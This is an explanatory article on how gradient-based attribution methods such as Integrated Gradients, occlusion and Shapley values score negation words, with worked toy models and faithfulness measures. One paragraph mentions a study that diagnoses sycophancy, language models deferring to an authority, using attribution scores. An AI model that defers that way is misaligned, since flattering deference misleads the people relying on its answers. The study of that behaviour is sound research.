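# How gradient-based attribution methods treat negation and other words that decide meaning

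## The basics of gradient attribution and of negation

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by giving each part of the input a score. In a text model the parts are words, and the scores come from gradients, or slopes, which measure how fast the output changes as the numbers that represent a word change. Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, correctly labels the sentence "The film is not good" as negative. It isn't obvious which word should get the credit. "Good" is the only word that expresses an opinion, but that opinion is positive. Removing "not" would make "positive" the correct label, even though "not" expresses no opinion by itself.

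Model developers want such scores mainly for finding faults. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions that classifiers for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it) tend to rely too heavily on negation words when they predict "contradiction". A score can expose this fault only if it is high when the output depends on "not" and low otherwise.

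### From words to a score

A text model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an early application of gradient scores to language, used 60 numbers per word; large language models use thousands. The network then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Information moves between positions in the process, so the numbers at "good" come to depend on the "not" in front of it. A classifier ends with one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function turns the logits into probabilities. A language model does the same with far more classes, because every token in its vocabulary is a candidate for the next token and gets its own logit.

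An attribution method needs a single number to explain, the target. For a classifier this is usually the logit or the probability of one class. The two are not interchangeable, because a probability also reflects how the class fares against its rivals and a logit does not. For a language model the target can be the score of the next token, or of a whole answer. *ABLE* (2026), a method that compares large language models by their attributions, adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, each given the question $q$ and the answer tokens before it:

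$$S_c = \sum_{j} \log P\left(o_c^{(j)} \mid q,\, o_c^{(<j)}\right)$$

One can also attribute the difference between two answers' scores, to explain why the output was "negative" rather than "positive". *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) explains the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's uncertainty, instead of one token's score. In tests that delete the tokens with high attribution scores and measure the effect, these versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

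### Plain gradient and Gradient × Input

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in each embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the target changes when that number increases slightly and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes every slope in one backward pass, so gradients take little compute.

Li and colleagues justified their use by analogy with linear models, where the weights show directly what each input contributes. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular input a straight-line function approximates it:

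$$f(e) \approx w \cdot e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e}$$

Here $f$ is the target and $e$ the embedding, and the slopes $w$ play the part of the weights. The size of those slopes is the plain gradient score, also called saliency. Writing $x_i$ for the embedding of word $i$:

$$\text{plain gradient}_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \right\rVert$$

An embedding has many dimensions, so the gradient for one word is a list of numbers, and the double bars don't specify how to reduce it to a single score. Suppose a word has a two-number embedding (2, 1) and its slopes are (0.3, −0.4). The L1 norm adds the absolute values and gives 0.7. The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, gives 0.5. The plain mean gives −0.05. All three are in use. The two norms are never negative, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) illustrates, so a large score for "not" doesn't show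 whether the word pushed the output towards "negative" or away from it. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) dropped saliency from their comparison in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

Gradient × Input keeps the sign. It multiplies each slope by the embedding's own value in that dimension and adds up the products:

$$\text{Gradient} \times \text{Input}_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$$

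For the example word the result is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, a small push in the target's favour. (Some implementations take a norm of the products instead of their sum, an option that *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) includes, and lose the sign again.)

Multiplying the gradient by the input also changes what the score measures. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish how strongly the output would react to a change in a word from how much the word contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a forecast of someone's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The slopes make the second investment look far more important. But if the person put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100, so nearly all the capital comes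 from the first. Like the slopes, a plain gradient on "not" measures sensitivity, in this case to a slight shift in the word's embedding. That is an odd thing to measure for a word that is either present or absent.

Bastings and colleagues counted six variants of the plain gradient, two of Gradient × Input and eight of Integrated Gradients. They found that the choice among them could have a significant effect on how well a method picked out words they had planted as giveaways. In one example, using the same classifier and the same sentence from a film review, the token "eastwood" got the highest score under the L2 norm, the lowest under Gradient × Input, and a middling one under Integrated Gradients.

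### Integrated Gradients

Both scores so far use the slope only at the actual input, where it may be zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the plain gradient and Gradient × Input are both zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

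Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it is common in trained networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took 20 passages of text, scaled the embeddings of the first ten words from zero to full strength, and plotted the score a language model gave to the next word. In all but one case, the score varied at intermediate strengths but had levelled off by full strength. They suspect that this flattening happens only after a network has learned a feature well, which would make the slope least informative where the model is most confident.

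Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), is to collect slopes along the whole way up. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information"; for text they recommend embeddings of all zeros. A straight path leads from the baseline to the real input $x$, with every word gaining strength at the same rate. IG averages the slope along that path and multiplies it by the distance travelled. For a single embedding dimension $i$:

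$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A word's score is the sum of the scores of its dimensions. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the function's whole rise. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

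The 2016 paper shows the difference on real text. Given "the shareholders claimed more", a language model assigned "than" a probability of 0.5307 as the next word.

| Score | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

The gradient scores are tiny, and the one for "more" is negative. IG attributes the prediction mostly to "more", which is what an English speaker would expect. This is a single, easy example, since "more" predicts "than" almost by itself.

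The IG scores in the table add up to 0.5322, very nearly the probability itself. That is no accident. IG satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score a meaning. A score of 0.66, for example, is 0.66 in the target's own units. Completeness also makes every score relative to the baseline, so a different baseline can change them all.

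Sundararajan and colleagues based the method on a weaker requirement, the sensitivity axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom, as the flat function shows, but IG satisfies it because completeness implies it. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

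The sensitivity axiom does not guarantee that IG will give "not" a nonzero score in "The film is not good". The axiom applies when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, but with an all-zero baseline, every word differs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that at least one feature still gets a nonzero score in that case. The axioms do not determine which one, so IG could give "not" a score close to zero without breaking any of them.

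### Occlusion, LRP and Shapley values

Studies of gradient scores often set other methods beside them as a check. Occlusion is the most direct. It blanks out one word, runs the model again and records the change:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

A variant deletes the word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution for language models, treats this kind of test as the ground truth for the other methods. The page also lists the usual objection that a sentence with a word missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is odd and not because the word mattered. This objection is weaker for "not", because "The film is good" is an ordinary sentence.

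Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $r_j$ among the units $i$ that fed it, in proportion to what each one sent:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_k z_{jk} + b_j}\; r_j$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant that unit $j$ adds. Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Other kinds of layer need their own rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function, but Bastings and Filippova cite results in which LRP did better than gradient methods on text classification.

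Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine the words joining the sentence one by one in random order. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when it joins, averaged over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ words, $S$ is a subset that excludes word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. Computing exact values takes $2^d$ evaluations, which is impractical beyond about 20 words, so tools such as SHAP estimate them from samples.

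### Negators, scope and other decisive words

A negator is a word or affix that reverses or cancels the meaning of other words. "Not", counting "n't", makes up 57% of negation cues in English, and "no" is second at 21%, according to *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) separates negation by free-standing words ("no", "not", "none") from affixal negation, which uses prefixes and suffixes such as "un-", "dis-", "non-" and "-less". It also counts implicit negation, in which a word such as "lack", "fail" or "refuse" is negative by its own meaning.

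The form of a negation matters for attribution because scores attach to tokens. If a model stores "unhappy" as a single token, "un-" has no score of its own, so we can't check whether the method gave it enough weight. The language model BERT splits "don't" into "don", an apostrophe and "t", which spreads the negator's score over several tokens. Signed scores such as IG's can be summed over these tokens, but norms can't be combined as simply.

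The scope of a negator is the part of the sentence whose meaning it reverses, which can include words before and after the negator. In an example from Kletz and colleagues, "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the scope includes the second "I" and "know anyone here" but not "I see" or "I must leave". Grammar usually determines the scope, but some sentences are ambiguous. "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there" may mean that Kim stayed away because of Bob, or that Kim went for some other reason.

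Negators are one kind of decisive word, meaning a word whose removal or replacement would change the correct answer. Intensifiers such as "incredibly" can change a verdict from positive to very positive. "Very little" cancels what follows it, so "a film with very little charm" is a complaint. "But" and "though" determine which of two clauses decides the verdict. Replacing the quantifier "some" with "all" can make a true statement false. A question word determines the kind of answer needed, such as a date for "when" or a number for "how many". Whether a word is decisive depends on the language and the task, not on the model. If a model ignores a decisive word, a score of zero for that word accurately describes the model's behavior.

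### Why negators are a hard case

Most words that attribution methods handle well have an effect that depends little on the words around them. "Hate" is negative in nearly any review, and "more" makes "than" likely whatever came before. "Not" has almost no sentiment and no topic of its own, and its effect depends on the words in its scope. It lowers the sentiment in "not good", raises it in "not bad", and barely changes it in "not only good but moving".

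Negation also doesn't simply reverse the sentiment of a word. Li and colleagues plotted their sentiment model's representations of short phrases. "Not good" and "not nice" were among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Linguists have long described the same asymmetry in English, where "not bad" is fainter praise than "good". The model had not learned to apply one fixed operation to whatever followed "not".

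Inside a network, the effect of "not" also spreads to other positions. Kletz and colleagues took the internal representation of a single word other than the negator and trained a small classifier to predict from it whether the sentence contained "not". Across four models, the classifiers were right 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At equal distance from "not", they did slightly better on words inside its scope than on words outside. Other words leave similar traces within their own clause, so this is not specific to negation. By the last layers, part of the effect of "not" is stored at the positions of other words, such as "good", and an attribution method has to trace it back to "not". Even a method that did so perfectly would still have to divide an effect between two words when neither produces it alone.

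## What it means to give a word enough weight

Whether a score for "not" is high enough depends on what the score should match. It could match the word's importance to the correct reading of the sentence, its importance to a particular model's output, or the importance a reader would expect it to have. These often coincide, so they are easy to confuse.

### Three standards

A word is decisive if it matters to the correct reading, regardless of how any model treats it. Faithfulness and plausibility are standards for explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the way the model reached its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. An explanation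 that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. Correct labels can't test faithfulness either, since a method has to explain wrong outputs as well as right ones. Bastings and Filippova add that model developers should care most about faithfulness, because their model may not work the way people expect.

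Researchers have often mixed up the standards. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a comparison that Murdoch and colleagues made using the phrase "used to be my favorite", from an online review. "Used to be" works much like a negator here, since it turns praise into a complaint. Murdoch and colleagues argued that their method was better than IG because only theirs marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person reads the phrase that way, but the model may have processed it differently.

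Ju and colleagues accept a match with human judgment as some evidence that attribution scores are faithful, because gradient methods use no human annotations and the match may well come from the model. They don't accept a mismatch as evidence that the scores are unfaithful, because scores that look absurd may accurately describe a model that relies on absurd correlations. Even a match is weak evidence, since attribution methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialized networks, which have learned nothing, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

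### The argument from a low score

Complaints that a method neglects negation tend to have the same structure:

1. "Not" reverses the meaning of the sentence.
2. The model's output depends on "not".
3. A good method gives large scores to whatever the output depends on.
4. This method gave "not" a small score.
5. So this is not a good method.

The reasoning is valid, but any of the first three premises can be false. People also use low attribution scores to criticize the model instead of the method. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examined CheXagent, a model that scores how well a text fits a chest X-ray. When a prompt denied a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the negation token got a relative attribution of 0.107. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the model was insensitive to negation, and rises to 0.112 and 0.127 after further training as signs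 of improvement. That conclusion assumes that the attribution method is reliable. Criticism of the method assumes instead that the model uses "not", and the low score alone doesn't show which assumption is correct.

Suppose first that a model ignores "not" and labels "The film is not good" as positive. A reader would expect "not" to score highly because it decides the sentence's meaning, but its faithful score is zero because the model ignored it. Language models do neglect negation in some tests, and they neglect larger parts of the input too. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, whereas picking at random among four options would match about 25% of the time. If an attribution method gave the words of those questions low scores, the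 scores might well be right, even though they would look wrong to a reader.

A defender of the argument can reply that it is easy to check whether the model's output depends on "not" by running the model on a minimal pair, with and without the word. If the outputs barely differ, the problem is in the model. If they differ a lot and "not" still scores near zero, the problem is at least partly in the attribution method.

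The minimal pair is less helpful when the model is right by luck. Imagine a classifier that adds up a fixed number for each word and calls any total above zero positive:

| Word | not | good | great | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The model's output for "not good" is −0.1, which is correctly negative, but its outputs for "not great" (+0.4) and "not bad" (−1.6) have the wrong sign. Because the model is purely additive, IG with an all-zero baseline, occlusion and Shapley values all give "not" a score of −0.6 in every sentence. In "not good" that is the largest score in magnitude, so a reader would be satisfied, even though the model cannot reverse a word's sentiment. In "not great" it is smaller than the score of "great", and the same reader might blame the attribution method. In both sentences, "not" changes the output by only 0.6. The premise about large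 scores fails because an output can depend on a word only modestly, and that word should then get a modest score.

Something like this may happen in real models. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found that language models predict negative sentiment too often for words with negative affixes such as "un-", and that IG gives those affixes high scores. The paper describes the affixes as flipping the sentiment of the root from positive or neutral to negative, but reversing a neutral word should leave it neutral. A model that had only learned to treat the affix as a bad sign would also predict negative sentiment too often. So a high score for a negator doesn't show that the model handles negation correctly. Testing that requires trying the negator on both positive and negative words.

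Double negation causes a different problem. Suppose a model handles the sentence "It is not true that the film is not good" perfectly. Its output starts at +1 if "good" is present and 0 if it is missing, and each "not" flips the sign. The other words have no effect.

| Word | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| first "not" | 2 | 1/3 |
| second "not" | 2 | 1/3 |
| good | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 |

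Removing either "not" changes the output from +1 to −1, so occlusion gives each of them 2. The Shapley value averages over the six orders in which the three words can be added. A given "not" lowers the output by 2 in one order, raises it by 2 in two orders and does nothing in the other three, which averages to 1/3. Both columns are correct. Anyone who insists on large scores for whatever the output depends on will prefer occlusion, but it seems odd to credit each "not" with twice the effect of "good" when removing both leaves the output unchanged. The best reply on behalf of the argument is to state the comparison in advance, for example "this sentence against the same sentence without its second 'not'", because a small score would be a mistake relative to that comparison.

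Finally, the negator may sit outside the clause that matters, as in "I did not see it in a cinema, but the film is good." Here "not" doesn't reverse the verdict, so the argument's first premise is false. If the model handles the scope of "not" correctly, a low score is correct by all three standards, and a high score would be worrying. The remedy is to test methods only on sentences where the negator decides the answer, because an average over every "not" in a collection of reviews would mix these sentences with ones where it doesn't.

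### Size, sign and credit

An attribution score can have a sign as well as a size, and for a negator the sign can be more informative. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "The film is not good" as positive, and the scores are computed for the "positive" class. A score near zero for "not" suggests that the negation had no effect, while a large negative score suggests that it had an effect but "good" outweighed it. The two faults probably need different fixes.

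*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) computed IG scores for 2.44 million tokens in five language models and found that about half were negative. The largest negative scores were overwhelmingly on punctuation, formatting and function words such as "the", "is" and "of". The study kept only the positive scores because its purpose was to find which words push a model towards deferring to an authority. This would be a poor choice for a study of negation, because "not" is also a function word and its score would be discarded whenever it worked against the model's answer.

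Being able to change an output is different from being responsible for it. In the double negation, each "not" can change the output by 2, but the two together leave it unchanged. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) address a related ambiguity by giving every token two scores. A word is necessary to the extent that the output would change without it, and sufficient to the extent that it would produce the same output in other contexts. "Not" is necessary for the classification of "The film is not good", but far from sufficient, since plenty of favorable reviews contain "not". "Awful" is close to sufficient, but it isn't necessary in a review with five other complaints. Balkır and colleagues applied the two scores to hate speech detectors and found that different values for words that name social groups corresponded to different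 kinds of false positives, which a single score per word would not have distinguished.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Nobody can look up the true importance of a word to a model, so researchers change the input and see whether the output responds as the scores suggest. Sarpong and Commey observe that they have turned this idea into several measures that are not equivalent. Two of the most common start by selecting a set $R$ of words, usually the few with the highest scores. With $s$ as the model's score for the class it predicted:

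$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because keeping only those words should nearly preserve the prediction. A negator tends to do well on comprehensiveness, but it does badly on sufficiency unless $R$ also includes the word it reverses, since "not" without "good" gives little information about a film.

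Other perturbation measures remove words step by step in order of their scores and average the drop in output. Infidelity uses the scores themselves and not just their order. It treats them as predictions of what each change will do and takes the average squared error:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - \left[s(x) - s(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a chosen set. If each change removes one word, $\phi \cdot I$ is that word's score.

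For negation, infidelity depends heavily on the choice of changes. In the double-negation example, if each change removes one of the three words, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 by construction, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. If the change instead removes both negators at once, occlusion does worse than the Shapley values. The output stays the same, so the right prediction is 0, but the Shapley values predict a drop of 2/3, for a squared error of about 0.4, and the occlusion scores predict a drop of 4, for a squared error of 16. Sarpong and Commey also list completeness as a possible measure. The Shapley values satisfy it, but the occlusion scores don't, because they add up to 5 when the output is 1.

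Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three candidate explanations, selecting the top two features of each:

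| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output more than removing any other feature, but feature 1 has almost no effect when most of the others are gone, rather like a negator without the word it negates.

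The way a test removes words also affects which attribution method scores best. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on one sentiment classifier. One scores each word by deleting it, one averages over likely replacements, and one uses padding tokens. Each did best when the test removed words the same way. They conclude that these tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, and that a researcher could make any of the three win by choosing the test.

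One problem is that a model may behave erratically on altered text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of changes. The scores must predict the effects of those changes, and the model must have been trained on text altered in the same way. Another remedy, which Sarpong and Commey consider one of the more defensible, is to mask the top-scored words throughout the dataset, train a new model on what is left, and check whether accuracy falls further than it does after random masking. But the new model is not the one being explained, and if every "not" were masked in its training data, it might learn to rely on other clues.

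Shanklin and colleagues don't think better measurement will end the disagreement, because in their view an explanation doesn't come with a definite claim. A highlighted "not" could mean that the output depends on the word, that the highlighted words are enough to produce the output, or that changing the word would shift the output by a certain amount. One has to choose the claim that suits the purpose and then test it. For someone asking whether a method missed a negator, the natural claim is that the output depends on that word, which favors testing with comprehensiveness or a minimal pair. Sufficiency would count against "not" merely because it needs another word to act on.

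According to Jacovi and Goldberg, heat maps, which color each word by its score, rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently. They report this as an assumption of the field and don't necessarily endorse it. Negation clearly violates this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider perfect faithfulness unattainable and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. By that standard, a method could be good enough for film reviews in general but not for sentences that contain "not".

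### How people read the scores

Plausibility is easier to study because one can ask people. The simplest approach is to compare scores with the words that people pick out. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) did this for a model that predicts how guilty readers will think a suspect is. Words that people highlighted tended to get higher IG scores, but the size of a word's score had almost no correlation with how often people highlighted it (r = 0.07). The paper suggests that the model and the readers relied on different information, but the approximations in IG could also be the cause, as with a low score for "not".

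In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) recruited 800 crowd workers to guess a text's label, such as whether a film review was positive or negative. The workers saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 top-scored words, in their original positions, with dots in place of the rest. A missing "not" could lead them to the wrong label, because someone who sees "good" and a row of dots will probably guess "positive".

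IG scored highest on both datasets. The score is a weighted average of the percentage of texts that workers labeled correctly. On film reviews, IG scored 82.3, the plain gradient 79.5, Gradient × Input 52.1 and words chosen at random 42.9. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the text, came last with 39.0, although it had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency in earlier published results. With IG, workers labeled 28 of the 100 film reviews correctly when they saw fewer words but incorrectly when they saw more. They labeled one negative review correctly from 5 or 10 words but not from 20 or more, probably because words such as "well" misled them.

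These results are encouraging for IG, but they reveal little about negators in particular. A long review usually contains several clues to its verdict, so a worker can often identify the verdict without seeing the "not". A method can also score well on this test by choosing words that suggest the right label to a person, whether or not the model used them. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with texts that the model had misclassified. For news articles, the top five words under IG led workers to the correct category in 50 of 100 cases, compared with 15 for random words. If those words had driven the model to the wrong category, one would expect them to mislead people too.

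Even when a score is right, people may misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences with randomly colored words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. The color had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But workers also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. "Not" has three letters and almost no sentiment, so it probably looks less important than "terrible" in the same shade of red.

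The word-length effect appeared again in a German study and in one that used real IG scores, but the sentiment effect did not appear with the IG scores. Replacing the colors with a bar above each word removed the length effect, so bars are an easy way to help readers notice a short negator.

How important a word seems to readers also depends on the colors of its neighbors. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), 100 crowd workers rated words in Wikipedia sentences in the same way. With random colors, a strongly colored word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right, which could make the word before it seem more or less important. A strongly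 colored "good" might therefore make the "not" before it seem more important, or less.

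## A worked example with "not good"

With a trained network, it is hard to tell whether a low score for "not" comes from the method or from the model. A made-up model that is small enough to work out by hand avoids this difficulty, because we know exactly how it uses "not". It has two inputs. The number $g$ is the sentiment of the adjective, 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The number $n$ is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. A positive output means praise and a negative output means criticism:

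$$f(g, n) = g\,(1 - 2n)$$

The bracket is 1 without "not", so the output is the adjective's own sentiment, and −1 with "not", which flips that sentiment. The model gets all four phrases right: 1 for "good" and "not bad", −1 for "bad" and "not good". The baseline is zero for both inputs, which makes the output zero too. A real model represents each word with an embedding instead of a single number, so $n = 0.5$ corresponds to the embedding of "not" scaled by one half.

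### Scores for "not good" and "not bad"

The gradient methods start from two slopes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial g} = 1 - 2n, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial n} = -2g$$

For "not good", where both inputs are 1, the slopes are −1 for "good" and −2 for "not". The plain gradient uses only their absolute values, so "good" gets 1 and "not" gets 2. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by its input, so "good" gets −1 and "not" gets −2. These add up to −3, but the output is only 1 below its baseline, so completeness fails.

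Occlusion gives the same two scores. Setting $g$ to zero changes the output from −1 to 0, and setting $n$ to zero changes it from −1 to 1, so the scores are −1 and −2. Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion equals the input multiplied by its average slope as that input alone rises from zero to its actual value. In this model, the slope for one input is constant while the other input is fixed, so the average slope equals the slope at the actual value.

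IG raises both inputs together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, $g$ and $n$ both equal $\alpha$:

$$\text{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -2\alpha \, d\alpha = -1$$

Strengthening "good" raises the output during the first half of the path, while "not" is below half strength, and lowers it by the same total amount during the second half. These effects cancel, so "good" gets an attribution of zero and "not" gets the whole −1.

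The Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two possible orders. If "good" is added first, it adds 1 and then "not" subtracts 2. If "not" is added first, it has nothing to reverse and adds 0, and then "good" subtracts 1. The averages are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", the same as IG's attributions.

| Method | "not good": good | "not good": not | "not bad": bad | "not bad": not |
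|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For "not bad", every signed score has the same size as for "not good" but the opposite sign. "Not" lowers the output in "not good" and raises it in "not bad", as a word that reverses its neighbor should.

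None of these five methods gives the negator too little weight here. If any word gets too little, it is "good", which IG and the Shapley values score at zero even though the output depends on it. Ancona and colleagues explain that no method could satisfy everyone, because one number per word is too little to describe a nonlinear model. Measured by removal, "good" contributes −1 to the output, "not" contributes −2, and the two together contribute −1. Perfect scores would match all three values, but −1 and −2 don't add up to −1. Occlusion matches the first two and IG matches the third. The mismatch arises because the two words interact.

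LRP does not give unique scores for this model, because its basic sharing rule covers sums and the model multiplies, so it needs an extra rule for products. One such rule could treat the adjective as a signal and the negator as a gate that the signal passes through, and give all the relevance to the signal. "Good" would then get −1, and "not" would get 0 solely because of this rule, even though the model handles negation perfectly.

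### A weaker negator

Real models may reverse sentiment only partly. A constant $c$ sets the strength of the negator:

$$f(g, n) = g\,(1 - cn)$$

For "not good", the output is $1 - c$. Integrated gradients (IG) assigns $1 - c/2$ to "good" and $-c/2$ to "not", while occlusion assigns $1 - c$ to "good" and $-c$ to "not".

| Strength $c$ | Output | IG: good | IG: not | Occlusion: good | Occlusion: not |
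|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

IG gives the adjective a larger score than the negator, ignoring sign, whenever $c$ is below 1, which is exactly when the model wrongly treats "not good" as praise. Suppose $c$ is 0.8. IG then assigns 0.6 to "good" and −0.4 to "not". The model's output is positive, so the low score for "not" reflects a weakness of the model. A reader who expects "not" to dominate may instead conclude that IG underrates negation.

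Under occlusion, the adjective outweighs the negator only when $c$ is below 0.5, so at 0.8 "not" ranks higher. That isn't a mistake either, since removing "not" would raise the output from 0.2 to 1. The sentiment model of Li and colleagues placed "not bad" nearer to negative words than to positive ones, roughly as if $c$ were below 1 for "bad". For such a model, IG would probably favor "bad", and occlusion might favor "not".

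The link between IG's ranking and the model's prediction depends on having only two words. When their scores have opposite signs and add up to the output, the score with the larger magnitude must have the same sign as the output. In a longer sentence, the other words' scores also contribute to the output, so the link may not hold.

A model that only adds up word scores, such as $f = g - 0.5n$, fails in a different way. It outputs 0.5 for "not good" and −1.5 for "not bad", both with the wrong sign. Every signed method faithfully gives "not" a score of −0.5 in both phrases, as in the earlier example of a classifier with fixed word values.

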